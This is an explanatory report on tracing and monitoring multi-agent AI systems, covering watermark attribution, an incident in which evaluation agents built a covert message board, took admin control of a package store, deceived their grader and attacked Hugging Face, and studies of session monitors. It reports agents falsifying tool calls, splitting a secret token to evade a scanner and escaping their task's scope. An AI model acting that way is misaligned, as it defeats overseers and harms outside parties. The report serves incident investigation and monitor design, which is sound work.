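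### Marking the text itself

Sometimes an auditor has no logs, only the agents' final answer in an email sent months earlier. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparing for this with a method called implicit execution tracing. Each agent leaves a faint statistical mark in its choice of words, and the auditor later uses these marks to work out which agent wrote which passage.

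It works as follows:

1. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A higher score makes the token more likely.
2. The agent's software uses a key that belongs to that agent to raise some scores slightly and lower others. The choice of tokens also depends on the text just before, so the same words aren't always the favoured ones.
3. The model picks a token from the adjusted scores. Over a long passage, it picks favoured tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would.
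4. The auditor has a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token in the text and each key, the auditor calculates how strongly that key would have favoured that token.
5. The auditor averages these values over a sliding window, looks for places where the leading agent changes, and assigns each passage between two such places to the agent that leads there.

If x_j(a) is the value of the token at position j under agent a's key, the average over a window of w tokens that starts at position t is

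`f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + ... + x_(t+w-1)(a)] / w`

The key used to write the passage gives a positive average, while other keys give an average near zero. A single token provides almost no evidence, because chance variation is much larger than the effect. Averaging over 64 tokens reduces that variation to an eighth if it is independent from token to token. A very wide window also works poorly, because it covers text by several agents. In a test with four agents in a chain, a 64-token window worked best, with 86.3% of tokens assigned correctly. Two runs with a 256-token window gave 76.7% and 63.9%.

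#### Who wrote each token

Nian and colleagues tested the method with four, five and six agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, in a star, the agents work through one central agent, and in a tree, the work branches out. Each of the nine combinations had 484 examples. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models couldn't help identify them.

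| Method | Share of tokens assigned to the right agent, across the nine settings |
| --- | --- |
| Implicit execution tracing | 0.818 to 0.867 |
| Two simpler watermarks, with a separate key for each agent | 0.744 to 0.842 |
| A statistical model that compares wording with a prototype for each agent | 0.729 to 0.766 |
| A large language model that guesses from the text | 0.192 to 0.321 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four agents and about 17% with six, so the language models did little better than chance. The watermark beat the better of the two simpler ones by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. The arrangement of the agents made little difference. The marks had no measurable effect on accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, though samples of that size could miss a small loss.

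#### Why another result is so much lower

The same paper reports much lower percentages from a separate test, which measured how often a language model named the agent at fault for a failed task. This test used different data, an existing collection of failures that people had annotated with the agent at fault. When all the agents' names were removed from the transcripts, the model named the right agent in 21.51 to 24.45% of cases with the method's marks and in 0 to 4.17% without them.

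| How the model read the transcript | Names intact, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, with marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 54.33% | 4.17% | 24.45% |
| Step by step | 35.20% | 0.00% | 21.51% |
| By repeatedly halving it | 44.13% | 0.00% | 21.98% |

With every name in place, the model identified the agent at fault only about a third to a half of the time. After the names were removed, a correct answer required the marks to restore the right name and the model to pick the right agent. The marked transcripts kept between 45% and 65% of the accuracy they had with names. That is less than expected if the marks restored about 85% of the names, as the token results might suggest, so the method probably recovered identities less well on these transcripts, or its mistakes led the model to pick the wrong agent.

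The scores without marks were near zero because the researchers had replaced every agent's name with "Agent", which left the model with no correct name to give. A score above 20% is a real gain over that, but a weak basis for blaming anyone, since in a case with four agents, picking one of their names at random would be right 25% of the time.

#### What the marks cannot recover

The method recovers the order in which passages by different agents appear in the final text, but not who sent messages to whom. In the refund case, A might tell the customer "we have refunded £400 for your kettles", and the marks would attribute the whole sentence to A, if it were long enough to attribute. C's lookup and B's instruction to E would have left no trace in it.

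Actions are even harder to mark. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' actions, reports that most of the marked tokens disappear when software turns an agent's decision into a tool call and a structured record. Also, often only one tool makes sense for a step, so pushing the agent towards another would spoil the task. Some researchers have therefore begun to put the marks into the agent's choice of actions instead of its wording.

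Rewriting text weakens the marks in it. In Nian and colleagues' tests, translating text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. The tests did not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks, which the researchers considered out of scope.

The method also requires every operator to install the marking software and register a key before the agents start, so it can't help with text that agents have already written without the software. This kind of recovery also can't restore fields that no software recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a broader paper on how to make agents answerable for their actions, treats it as a fallback for when logs are missing, not a substitute for good logs.

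### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to reconstruct joint activity that nobody had planned. It had launched tens of thousands of agents as separate runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, so its software had no shared session or parent agent to record. The agents could all reach Artifactory, an internal store from which they fetched software packages, and some of them turned it into the message board mentioned earlier. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

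According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board in Artifactory around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found signs that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet know of the message board or see why the contact between agents mattered. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and a new board appeared the next day.

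OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. It connected that activity to the attack on July 20. A few people at OpenAI had already linked separate runs to one message board on June 27, but their finding was not connected to the later alerts. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

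At least before July, the package store's own records would have been a poor way to identify individual agents, because OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6.

### Rebuilding the messages and their times

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, conducted the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a collection of agents' transcripts.

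The copy of the board held about 20 million files and folders, and roughly 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz". The agents used this prefix for their messages, probably because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like intentional communication.

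Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The investigators grouped the fragments by shared prefixes and numbering, put them in order and tried to decode the result. From about 1.05 million entries, they recovered 4,489 complete files and 1,366 recognizable but incomplete or damaged ones. Successful decoding is good evidence that the fragments were linked correctly, because fragments from unrelated files would rarely combine into a valid one. The remaining entries were about 63,000 ordinary messages and some that the investigators could not classify.

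There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They included the agents' written reasoning and their tool calls. Each had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, even though many of the agents ran for days.

The investigators filled in the times from clues in the transcripts. An agent sometimes asked its computer for the date, or received a web response containing the current time. The investigators used these times as anchors and spaced the actions between them evenly. For example, if entry 100 fell at 12:00 and entry 140 at 12:20, entry 110 would get the time 12:05.

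Wijk and colleagues tested these estimates by hiding a known time (an anchor), estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because anchors tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has another close by. OpenAI also looked up the correct times of 20 actions, which confirmed that the anchors were right to within seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

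Errors of that size matter little for a chart of hourly activity, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know which of two agents had an idea first when the agents were answering each other within minutes.

### Tracing writers and readers

To find the writer of a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it. Messages usually included the names that agents had chosen for themselves, which helped, but some agents with the same task picked almost identical names, and at least one agent posted under another's name by accident. Until their last visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a large project, when it was the name of an agent. With more transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its writer, and they concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent.

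Readers were harder to identify, because an agent that listed the board could receive thousands of messages at once. Wijk and colleagues counted a read only when the agent did something non-trivial with the message. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each section of the transcripts. Software then matched writes with reads by looking for distinctive strings.

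The result was a database of messages with known writers and readers. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, considerably more than the board itself held. Part of the excess arose because the software failed to match some copies of the same message, and a larger part probably came from agents' failed attempts to post. A failed post still appears as an action in the agent's transcript, but it can't have influenced another agent.

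Similar content and a plausible order in time aren't enough to link two actions, as the history of mailboxes on the board shows. On July 9 one agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it. About five hours later another agent created a similar folder. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its transcript shows it complaining about the crowded top level of the board and deciding to introduce a new convention. Without the transcript, it would seem to have copied the first agent. The investigators found clear copying only later, when an agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention.

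#### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the writers. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated this with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to their writers.

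The 285 transcripts, chosen for their relevance to the attack, had therefore left out most of the agents that discussed it. This gap could be seen only because the board was a separate record. The investigators asked for a broader set, so OpenAI searched for any agent that had interacted with the board in the relevant days and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

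They then repeated the check on the full collection of about 1,300:

| Result for 100 randomly sampled messages | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the exact tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in the investigators' report lists seven messages in the middle group, for a total of 101.) When the action was missing, the transcript had usually stopped too early or lost a section when the agent's computing environment was reset.

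From this, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The difference is activity missing from otherwise available transcripts. With a sample of 100 messages, these estimates are somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97% for the share of messages traced to an exact action, and just under 95% to almost 100% for the share traced to an agent.

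These percentages apply to one message board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, which the investigators believe was a small minority of the traffic. Tracing messages from the board can't test that belief, because the sample includes only messages that appeared there.

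#### One coordinator's reach

Once the investigators had matched writers with readers, they could follow assignments from agent to agent. The most prominent coordinator called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI redacted). It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents.

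That is 30% of the sample. With so few agents, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 49%, or about 180 to 590 of the 1,200. Agents that received an assignment also may not have carried it out.

Someone looking for the leader of the attack could easily misread the figure. Most of the assignments PHASEONE[big] sent were about ways to deceive the program that the agents believed would grade their work. It sent some assignments related to Hugging Face once the attack was under way, but Wijk and colleagues found that other agents were the attack's main coordinators. A diagram of all assignments would put PHASEONE[big] near the centre, and a reader would have to look at the content of the messages to see that much of its influence was outside the attack.

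### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't run the internal research model that had powered about 95% of the agents.

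The period covered leaves out some of the events. OpenAI told the investigators that agents had used improvised message boards since May and that agents later compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, after July 13. OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board before then, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy, when agents had more access.

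Agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The biggest reservation is that the investigators had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it, though they checked what they could. Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's labelling of the transcripts, and an AI agent did the searching for the check on 100 messages.

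The investigators caught mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and at one point it failed to make clear that an action was plainly deceptive. That tendency is a problem for inferring links, because an agent's account of why it acted is often the main evidence for what influenced it.

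GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected a lie.

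## What does a monitor gain by judging whole sessions?

A live monitor is software, often a second language model, that checks agents' work as they do it and can raise an alarm or stop them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the record it sees, when it gives a verdict, and how it scores suspicion. The operator also sets a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers the alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless work.

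Joining agents' records changes the first of these choices, because the monitor can then see what several agents did together.

### One refund under three monitors

In the refund case, each agent's step is ordinary by itself, but the customer asked for £40 and the payment is £400.

| What the monitor judges | What it has read when B orders the payment | Likely verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One action | "Refund £400 for order 881" | Acceptable |
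| B's history | The instruction about one damaged kettle, the answers from C and D, the order to pay | Odd, but nothing says what the customer wanted |
| The joined session | All of that, and the customer's request for £40 | Stop the payment |

If A had written "refund the customer for order 881", B's history would have looked normal too.

The session monitor must store the £40 before anyone knows the figure matters. It could keep the full text of every message, or a short running list of the order number, the sum requested, the items and the source of each entry. The list is quicker to check, but someone has to guess in advance which facts to include.

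The monitor also has only 1.1 seconds to reach a verdict. With E's slow clock corrected, B sent its instruction at 3.9 seconds and the payment began at 5.0. A language model may well need longer than that to read a long record, so the payment software has to wait for the verdict. Otherwise the monitor can only report the payment after it has been made.

Someone also has to decide where the monitor runs. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes separate monitoring agents, on the grounds that a working agent sees only its own part of a conversation and can't detect collusion across the group. A separate monitor can see the whole conversation only if every participant's messages reach it, so in the refund case E's company has to cooperate.

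### Experiments with accumulated history

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic records of an agent at work. In some, a user had split a harmful task into a median of seven harmless-looking requests. In others, a tool result such as an email contained a malicious instruction (prompt injection). They gave the same language model different views of these records and allowed false alarms on at most 10% of the harmless ones.

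| What the monitor read and scored | Split-up tasks caught | Split-up tasks with a well-timed first alarm | Injection attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole history, scoring the purpose of the requests together | 96% | 17% | No setting met the 10% limit |
| The whole history, scoring the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
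| Quotes that a model had picked from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two monitors that scored the agent's current action, one with the history and one without. Adding the history raised the catch rate from 78% to 94% on split-up tasks and from 82% to 99.7% on injection attacks.

Session history did not help every monitor. The one that scored the purpose of the requests flagged at least 63% of the harmless injection records at every threshold. Those records contained the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent had refused to follow it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text can't distinguish these records from the harmful ones, and a longer history only adds more of that text.

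An alarm was well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the harmful goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would stop innocent work, and one at message 71 would come too late. Most of the badly timed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps. Counting alarms up to four messages early as well timed raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points, so the monitors would be more useful than the scores in the table reflect to an operator who doesn't mind slightly early warnings. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same records they used to calculate the scores. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the timing scores on split-up tasks fell by about 12 points on average.

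A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for everyday use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful. The action-scoring monitor would catch about 9 of them with the history and about 8 without it. Either version could raise about 1,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would open roughly a hundred harmless cases for each harmful one. A separate check used runs in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that scored actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals.

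These experiments covered one agent at a time, and a single model wrote both the agent's messages and the simulated tool results. Pramod and colleagues extend their definitions to several agents but don't test that case.

#### When the full log does worse

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested attacks spread over many separate chats. One chat might list files, another read a configuration file, a third summarise the passwords in it and a fourth send a "report" to an outside address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged either each chat alone, all the chats in one long log, or a buffer of at most 50 entries selected by ranking software. A second set of attacks was harder to detect because each chat was worded more innocently.

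| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, first set (of 26) | Attacks caught, harder set (of 26) | False alarms on difficult harmless cases (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each chat alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50-entry buffer | 25 | 19 | 3 |

A monitor that read the whole log was no better at catching attacks than one that read each chat alone. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so no text was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the result to dilution, in which a few suspicious entries among many ordinary ones make the whole log look routine.

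The full log produced fewer false alarms. One reason may be that a monitor that judges chats separately has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, a case with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^100).

On the harder set, the two monitors caught partly different attacks. Eight triggered both, six triggered only the one reading single chats, and five triggered only the one reading the full log. Acting on an alarm from either monitor would catch 19 attacks, as many as the buffer did, but would also produce at least nine false alarms in the 14 difficult harmless cases.

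With only 26 attacks in the harder set, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 54% to 86% for the buffer and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, calls the figures directional. The data are synthetic, and every monitor used the same model. In both sets, the monitors using the full log and the buffer missed the one scenario about tacit collusion between agents. Their input was the messages sent to the agents, which may not show such coordination.

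#### Harm spread over several agents

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested several agents with deliberate attacks that became harmful only when three agents' contributions were combined. At a 5% false-alarm rate, monitors that read each contribution separately blocked none of 50 attacks, and most monitors with a wider view blocked few or none. A check that received the combined result in readable form blocked all 50. That check had been told what form the attack took, so Hu and Wang treat its score as an upper limit and do not consider the check a usable defence.

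They also prove a limit on any monitor that sees only one contribution:

`catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d`

Here d is the total variation distance, which measures how much the monitor's view differs between harmful and harmless work. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If d is 0.03 and the false alarm rate is 5%, no monitor can catch more than 8% of the harm, however capable its model.

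The same limit applies to honest mistakes. The instruction "Refund £400 for order 881" reads the same whether the customer asked for £400 or £40. If the wording is equally likely in both cases, d is 0 for a monitor that reads only that instruction, so the monitor can do no better than chance. The joined session also shows the amount the customer asked for, which lets the monitor tell the two cases apart. This is the clearest argument for giving it the whole session. The size of the gain in practice is less certain, because all three studies tested misuse, not accidents like this one.

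### OpenAI's monitoring of whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why the company adopted this kind of monitoring. An internal model built to work alone for long periods had found ways around individual controls. In one case, a scanner blocked an access token, a secret that gives entry to a system, and the model rearranged its work so that the token never appeared whole. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring. The monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

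OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and one of the misses it rated low-severity was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine if it hadn't timed out. The safeguards watch one model's long runs rather than the joined runs of several agents.

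OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had been working in research evaluations, but the company's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on internal coding work. Judging whole sessions helps a monitor only in the runs it covers.

#### The plan after the attack

In its August incident report, OpenAI says it wants monitoring on every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine the model's written reasoning (whose reliability is a separate problem), its tool actions and sequences of activity. The response is meant to work as follows:

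1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on software that ends evaluations when nobody answers a page. A 30-minute target would be far too slow for the refund, but it could help against an attack that develops over days.

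Most of the plan concerns what a monitor sees in a run. The part closest to session monitoring is a planned set of rules for escalating incidents, including unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs. The report doesn't explain how monitors will link the runs.

#### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its customer products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It offers three pieces of evidence:

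- In OpenAI's tests, its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
- With the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.
- A second model that reviews tool calls needing elevated permissions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, again in preliminary experiments.

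The filter result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to exploit security flaws. A filter that flags this work would probably have blocked the legitimate test along with the attack. The second result is about preventing bad behaviour, not detecting it. The review of tool calls is the most relevant, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or a false-alarm rate.

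OpenAI also claims that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it publishes no test results for that claim.

For now, these claims rest on OpenAI's word, because the report names no outside party that repeated any of the tests. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings but does not say whether these results were among them. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not these tests.

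### The cost of reading everything

Suppose 40 agents work on one task and each produces 50,000 tokens. The joined session has 2 million tokens, twice what fits in a one-million-token context window.

A live monitor may also have to read much of this text more than once. If each of the 40 agents takes 100 steps of 500 tokens, they take 4,000 steps in total, and how much the monitor reads depends on what it receives at each step.

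| What the monitor reads at every step | Total tokens read | Cost at $1 per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new step | 2 million | $2 |
| That agent's history so far | 101 million | $101 |
| The joined session so far | About 4 billion | About $4,000 |

(The price is only an illustration, and the last row ignores the limit of the context window.)

Model software can save computation by reusing its calculations for text that hasn't changed since the last reading. This works better for a log that grows only at the end than for a ranked buffer, where a new entry near the top changes everything below it. In one of Azarafrooz's tests, on average only about the first 44% of the buffer stayed the same between readings.

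The monitor can save more tokens by reading the joined session only before actions that are hard to undo. If 20 of the 4,000 steps are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, the monitor reads at most 20 × 2 million = 40 million tokens, about 1% of the 4 billion. A check that uses less compute can cover the other steps. This approach requires the operator to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

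Summaries reduce the reading further. Forty 1,000-token summaries total 40,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the session, and fit easily in one context window. But a summary of A's work might read "customer requested a refund for a damaged kettle", which is accurate but omits the £40. The model writing it is given only A's transcript, where nothing indicates that the amount will matter. Summaries can also lose the order of events, the source of a claim, or an odd phrase that would have linked two agents.

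Exact quotes are probably safer than paraphrases. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the monitor that scored quotes did nearly as well as those that read everything. Selection can still fail, as it did on the harder set, where Azarafrooz's buffer missed one attack that reading the full log caught, because the messages that revealed it no longer ranked among the top 50.

### When the session has the wrong boundary

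Mistakes in grouping records also affect a monitor that judges whole sessions. Suppose software merges into one session all 200 refunds that involved records agent C in one day, and one of them is fraudulent. If the monitor pauses the session, 199 honest customers wait for their money. Their ordinary requests may also look like parts of a scheme because the monitor reads them alongside the fraudster's messages.

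Splitting a session wrongly can hide a violation from the monitor. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval when one customer receives more than £100 in a week. A customer opens four chats in one week and gets £90 in each. A monitor that treats every chat as a session sees four permitted refunds, not the £360 total. A lost trace header can cause the same problem within one refund by leaving the £40 in one session and the payment in another.

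Operators can limit both problems by running the monitor on more than one grouping, for instance by conversation and by customer account. An alarm is also more useful if it lists the entries that caused it and the links between them. A reviewer who finds that the only link is a shared records agent can then release the other 199 refunds.

### Privacy and how long to keep the record

A more complete session is less private, because the useful details are often personal. A customer asking for a refund may give a name and address, and may mention that the kettle burned a child. E needs none of this to make the payment. A joined session puts it all in one place, where a monitor, its operator and any human reviewer may be able to read it. Mistakenly merging sessions also exposes other customers' messages, and every false alarm may send a harmless conversation to a stranger.

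OpenTelemetry leaves message text out unless developers choose to record it, which protects customers but can prevent a session monitor from seeing the £40. One compromise is to let the monitor read the full text live and store only its verdict, the identifiers and a few quotes. An investigator then depends on the monitor having picked the right quotes. Another compromise is to store the text separately and let named staff read it only after an alarm, with a log of who looked. This keeps more evidence, but the personal data still exist and could leak.

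Deleting records limits what a monitor can detect. If a shop deletes message text after 30 days, its monitor can't compare the wording of this week's requests with the wording of requests from two months ago. The shop could still keep a few fields, such as account, date and amount, for longer than the text.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

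These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A shop's refund agents would probably fall outside both groups. Article 12 doesn't mention links between agents, so even a high-risk system might satisfy it with separate logs that share no identifier.

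## Why do chains of agents hide who is responsible?

Suppose the shop discovers the £400 refund after the customer has spent the money. It has lost £360 and wants someone to cover the loss, perhaps its own staff, the firm that built one of its agents, or the company that runs E. Even with every log joined, "who was responsible?" combines four questions that have different answers for this refund.

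| Question | Answer for the refund | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who performed the action? | E, which sent the payment | E's log and the payment system's log |
| Whose output caused it? | B's, which named £400; A's also contributed by leaving out the £40 | The transcripts, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise |
| Who authorized it? | Nobody approved £400. The customer asked for £40, D allowed a refund without a sum, and the shop had issued a key that permitted the payment | The customer's message, the shop's rules and the key's settings |
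| Who must answer for it? | Probably the shop's managers; perhaps also E's company, if its contract required it to check refunds | Law, contracts and the shop's own division of duties |

Attribution covers the first two rows, and good records can largely settle it. Responsibility, the last row, also depends on rules and judgement. Someone who confuses attribution with responsibility might bill E's company just because E made the payment.

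None of the five agents can fill the last row. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that human operators take care partly because a mistake could affect their own future. When an AI system makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. The shop can restrict B or switch it off, but B can't repay £360. It also isn't obvious which person should. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, though the agents don't reliably act as if they answer to that owner. The paper leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organization that deployed the agent.

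### How the answers get lost

#### One key for every agent

The agents share one key, so the payment system's log would look the same whether E, B or an intruder with a copy of the key sent the £400. OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential caused the same problem in the Hugging Face incident.

A shared key also hides what each agent is authorized to do, because it must have every permission that any of the agents needs. C only looks up orders, yet its key can make payments. Separate keys would fix this and would show that E made the payment, but not that E was following B's instruction.

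#### Instructions that lose a limit

The customer's limit disappeared in two steps. A left the sum out of its instruction and B left the kettle out of its own, so E received a clear, ordinary instruction.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, uses an idea from management theory to explain why chains of agents hide who is responsible. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without much thought. For current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set that range. An agent complies unless a request is a clear violation, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a whole chain. The sender may also leave something out because it wrongly assumes the receiver knows it.

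Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and ask the sender or a person to clarify it. B could have asked A how much the customer wanted, since A had named a kettle but no price. E had less reason to ask, because nothing in "refund £400" suggests a missing detail. Such questions probably help most near the start of a chain, while the wording still shows that something is missing.

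Stopping to ask also takes time. The refund has four handoffs, from A to B and from B to each of C, D and E. If an agent stops to ask at 5% of handoffs, about 19% of refunds will stop at least once (1 − 0.95^4).

#### Sub-agents that nobody picked

Suppose B found E in an online directory of payment agents and chose it for its low fee, and no employee of the shop had heard of E's company. Srinivasan, a postgraduate law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog in 2026, warns that a company may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

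*Auditable Agents* describes a similar case in which one agent gives a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill (a package of instructions or code that an agent can load). The log records the resulting call to an outside service, but not who started the task or that the second agent selected the skill while running. Nian and colleagues leave open the question of what minimum information such a skill should carry, but suggest candidates such as a signature, a version and the scope of its permissions.

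For the refund, the shop would also need B's reason for choosing E and the list that B chose from. Even without that information, the shop could ask who gave B the directory and let B hire payment agents unsupervised.

#### Records split between companies

E's company can truthfully say that it received an instruction to pay £400, and the shop can truthfully say that its customer asked for £40. Neither can check the other's account without seeing the other's logs, and each has little reason to share its own. Nian and colleagues also list as an open problem how several companies, each holding only part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict.

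Responsibility is harder to trace when the agents belong to separate companies, but the same problem can arise within one company. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a coordinator that has authority over sub-agents but can barely see their reasoning, while the sub-agents control the action and lack the wider context.

#### Joint causes

*Debugging multi-agent AI*, by an engineer at Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a fault in a system of three agents. One argued for a technical proposal and another against it. The third read both briefs and was supposed to write a balanced analysis, but its analyses kept leaning to one side.

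The engineer traced this to web searches. The first agent got three or four solid pieces of evidence per search, while the second used search terms that returned a single generic result. The third agent gave more weight to the better-sourced brief, as a careful reader would. No step produced an error message.

Sentry attributes the bug to one agent's tool call and, a few paragraphs later, to the interaction between agents. Both descriptions are fair. Better search terms would have prevented the problem, and a rule requiring the third agent to compare the amount of evidence on each side might have too. Whether someone calls the search terms or the missing rule "the cause" may depend on which is easier to fix.

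The refund only partly fits this pattern, because B chose the sum poorly. If the shop had told B to refund whatever total C reported, every agent would have followed its instructions correctly, and the fault would lie in how the instructions fitted together.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

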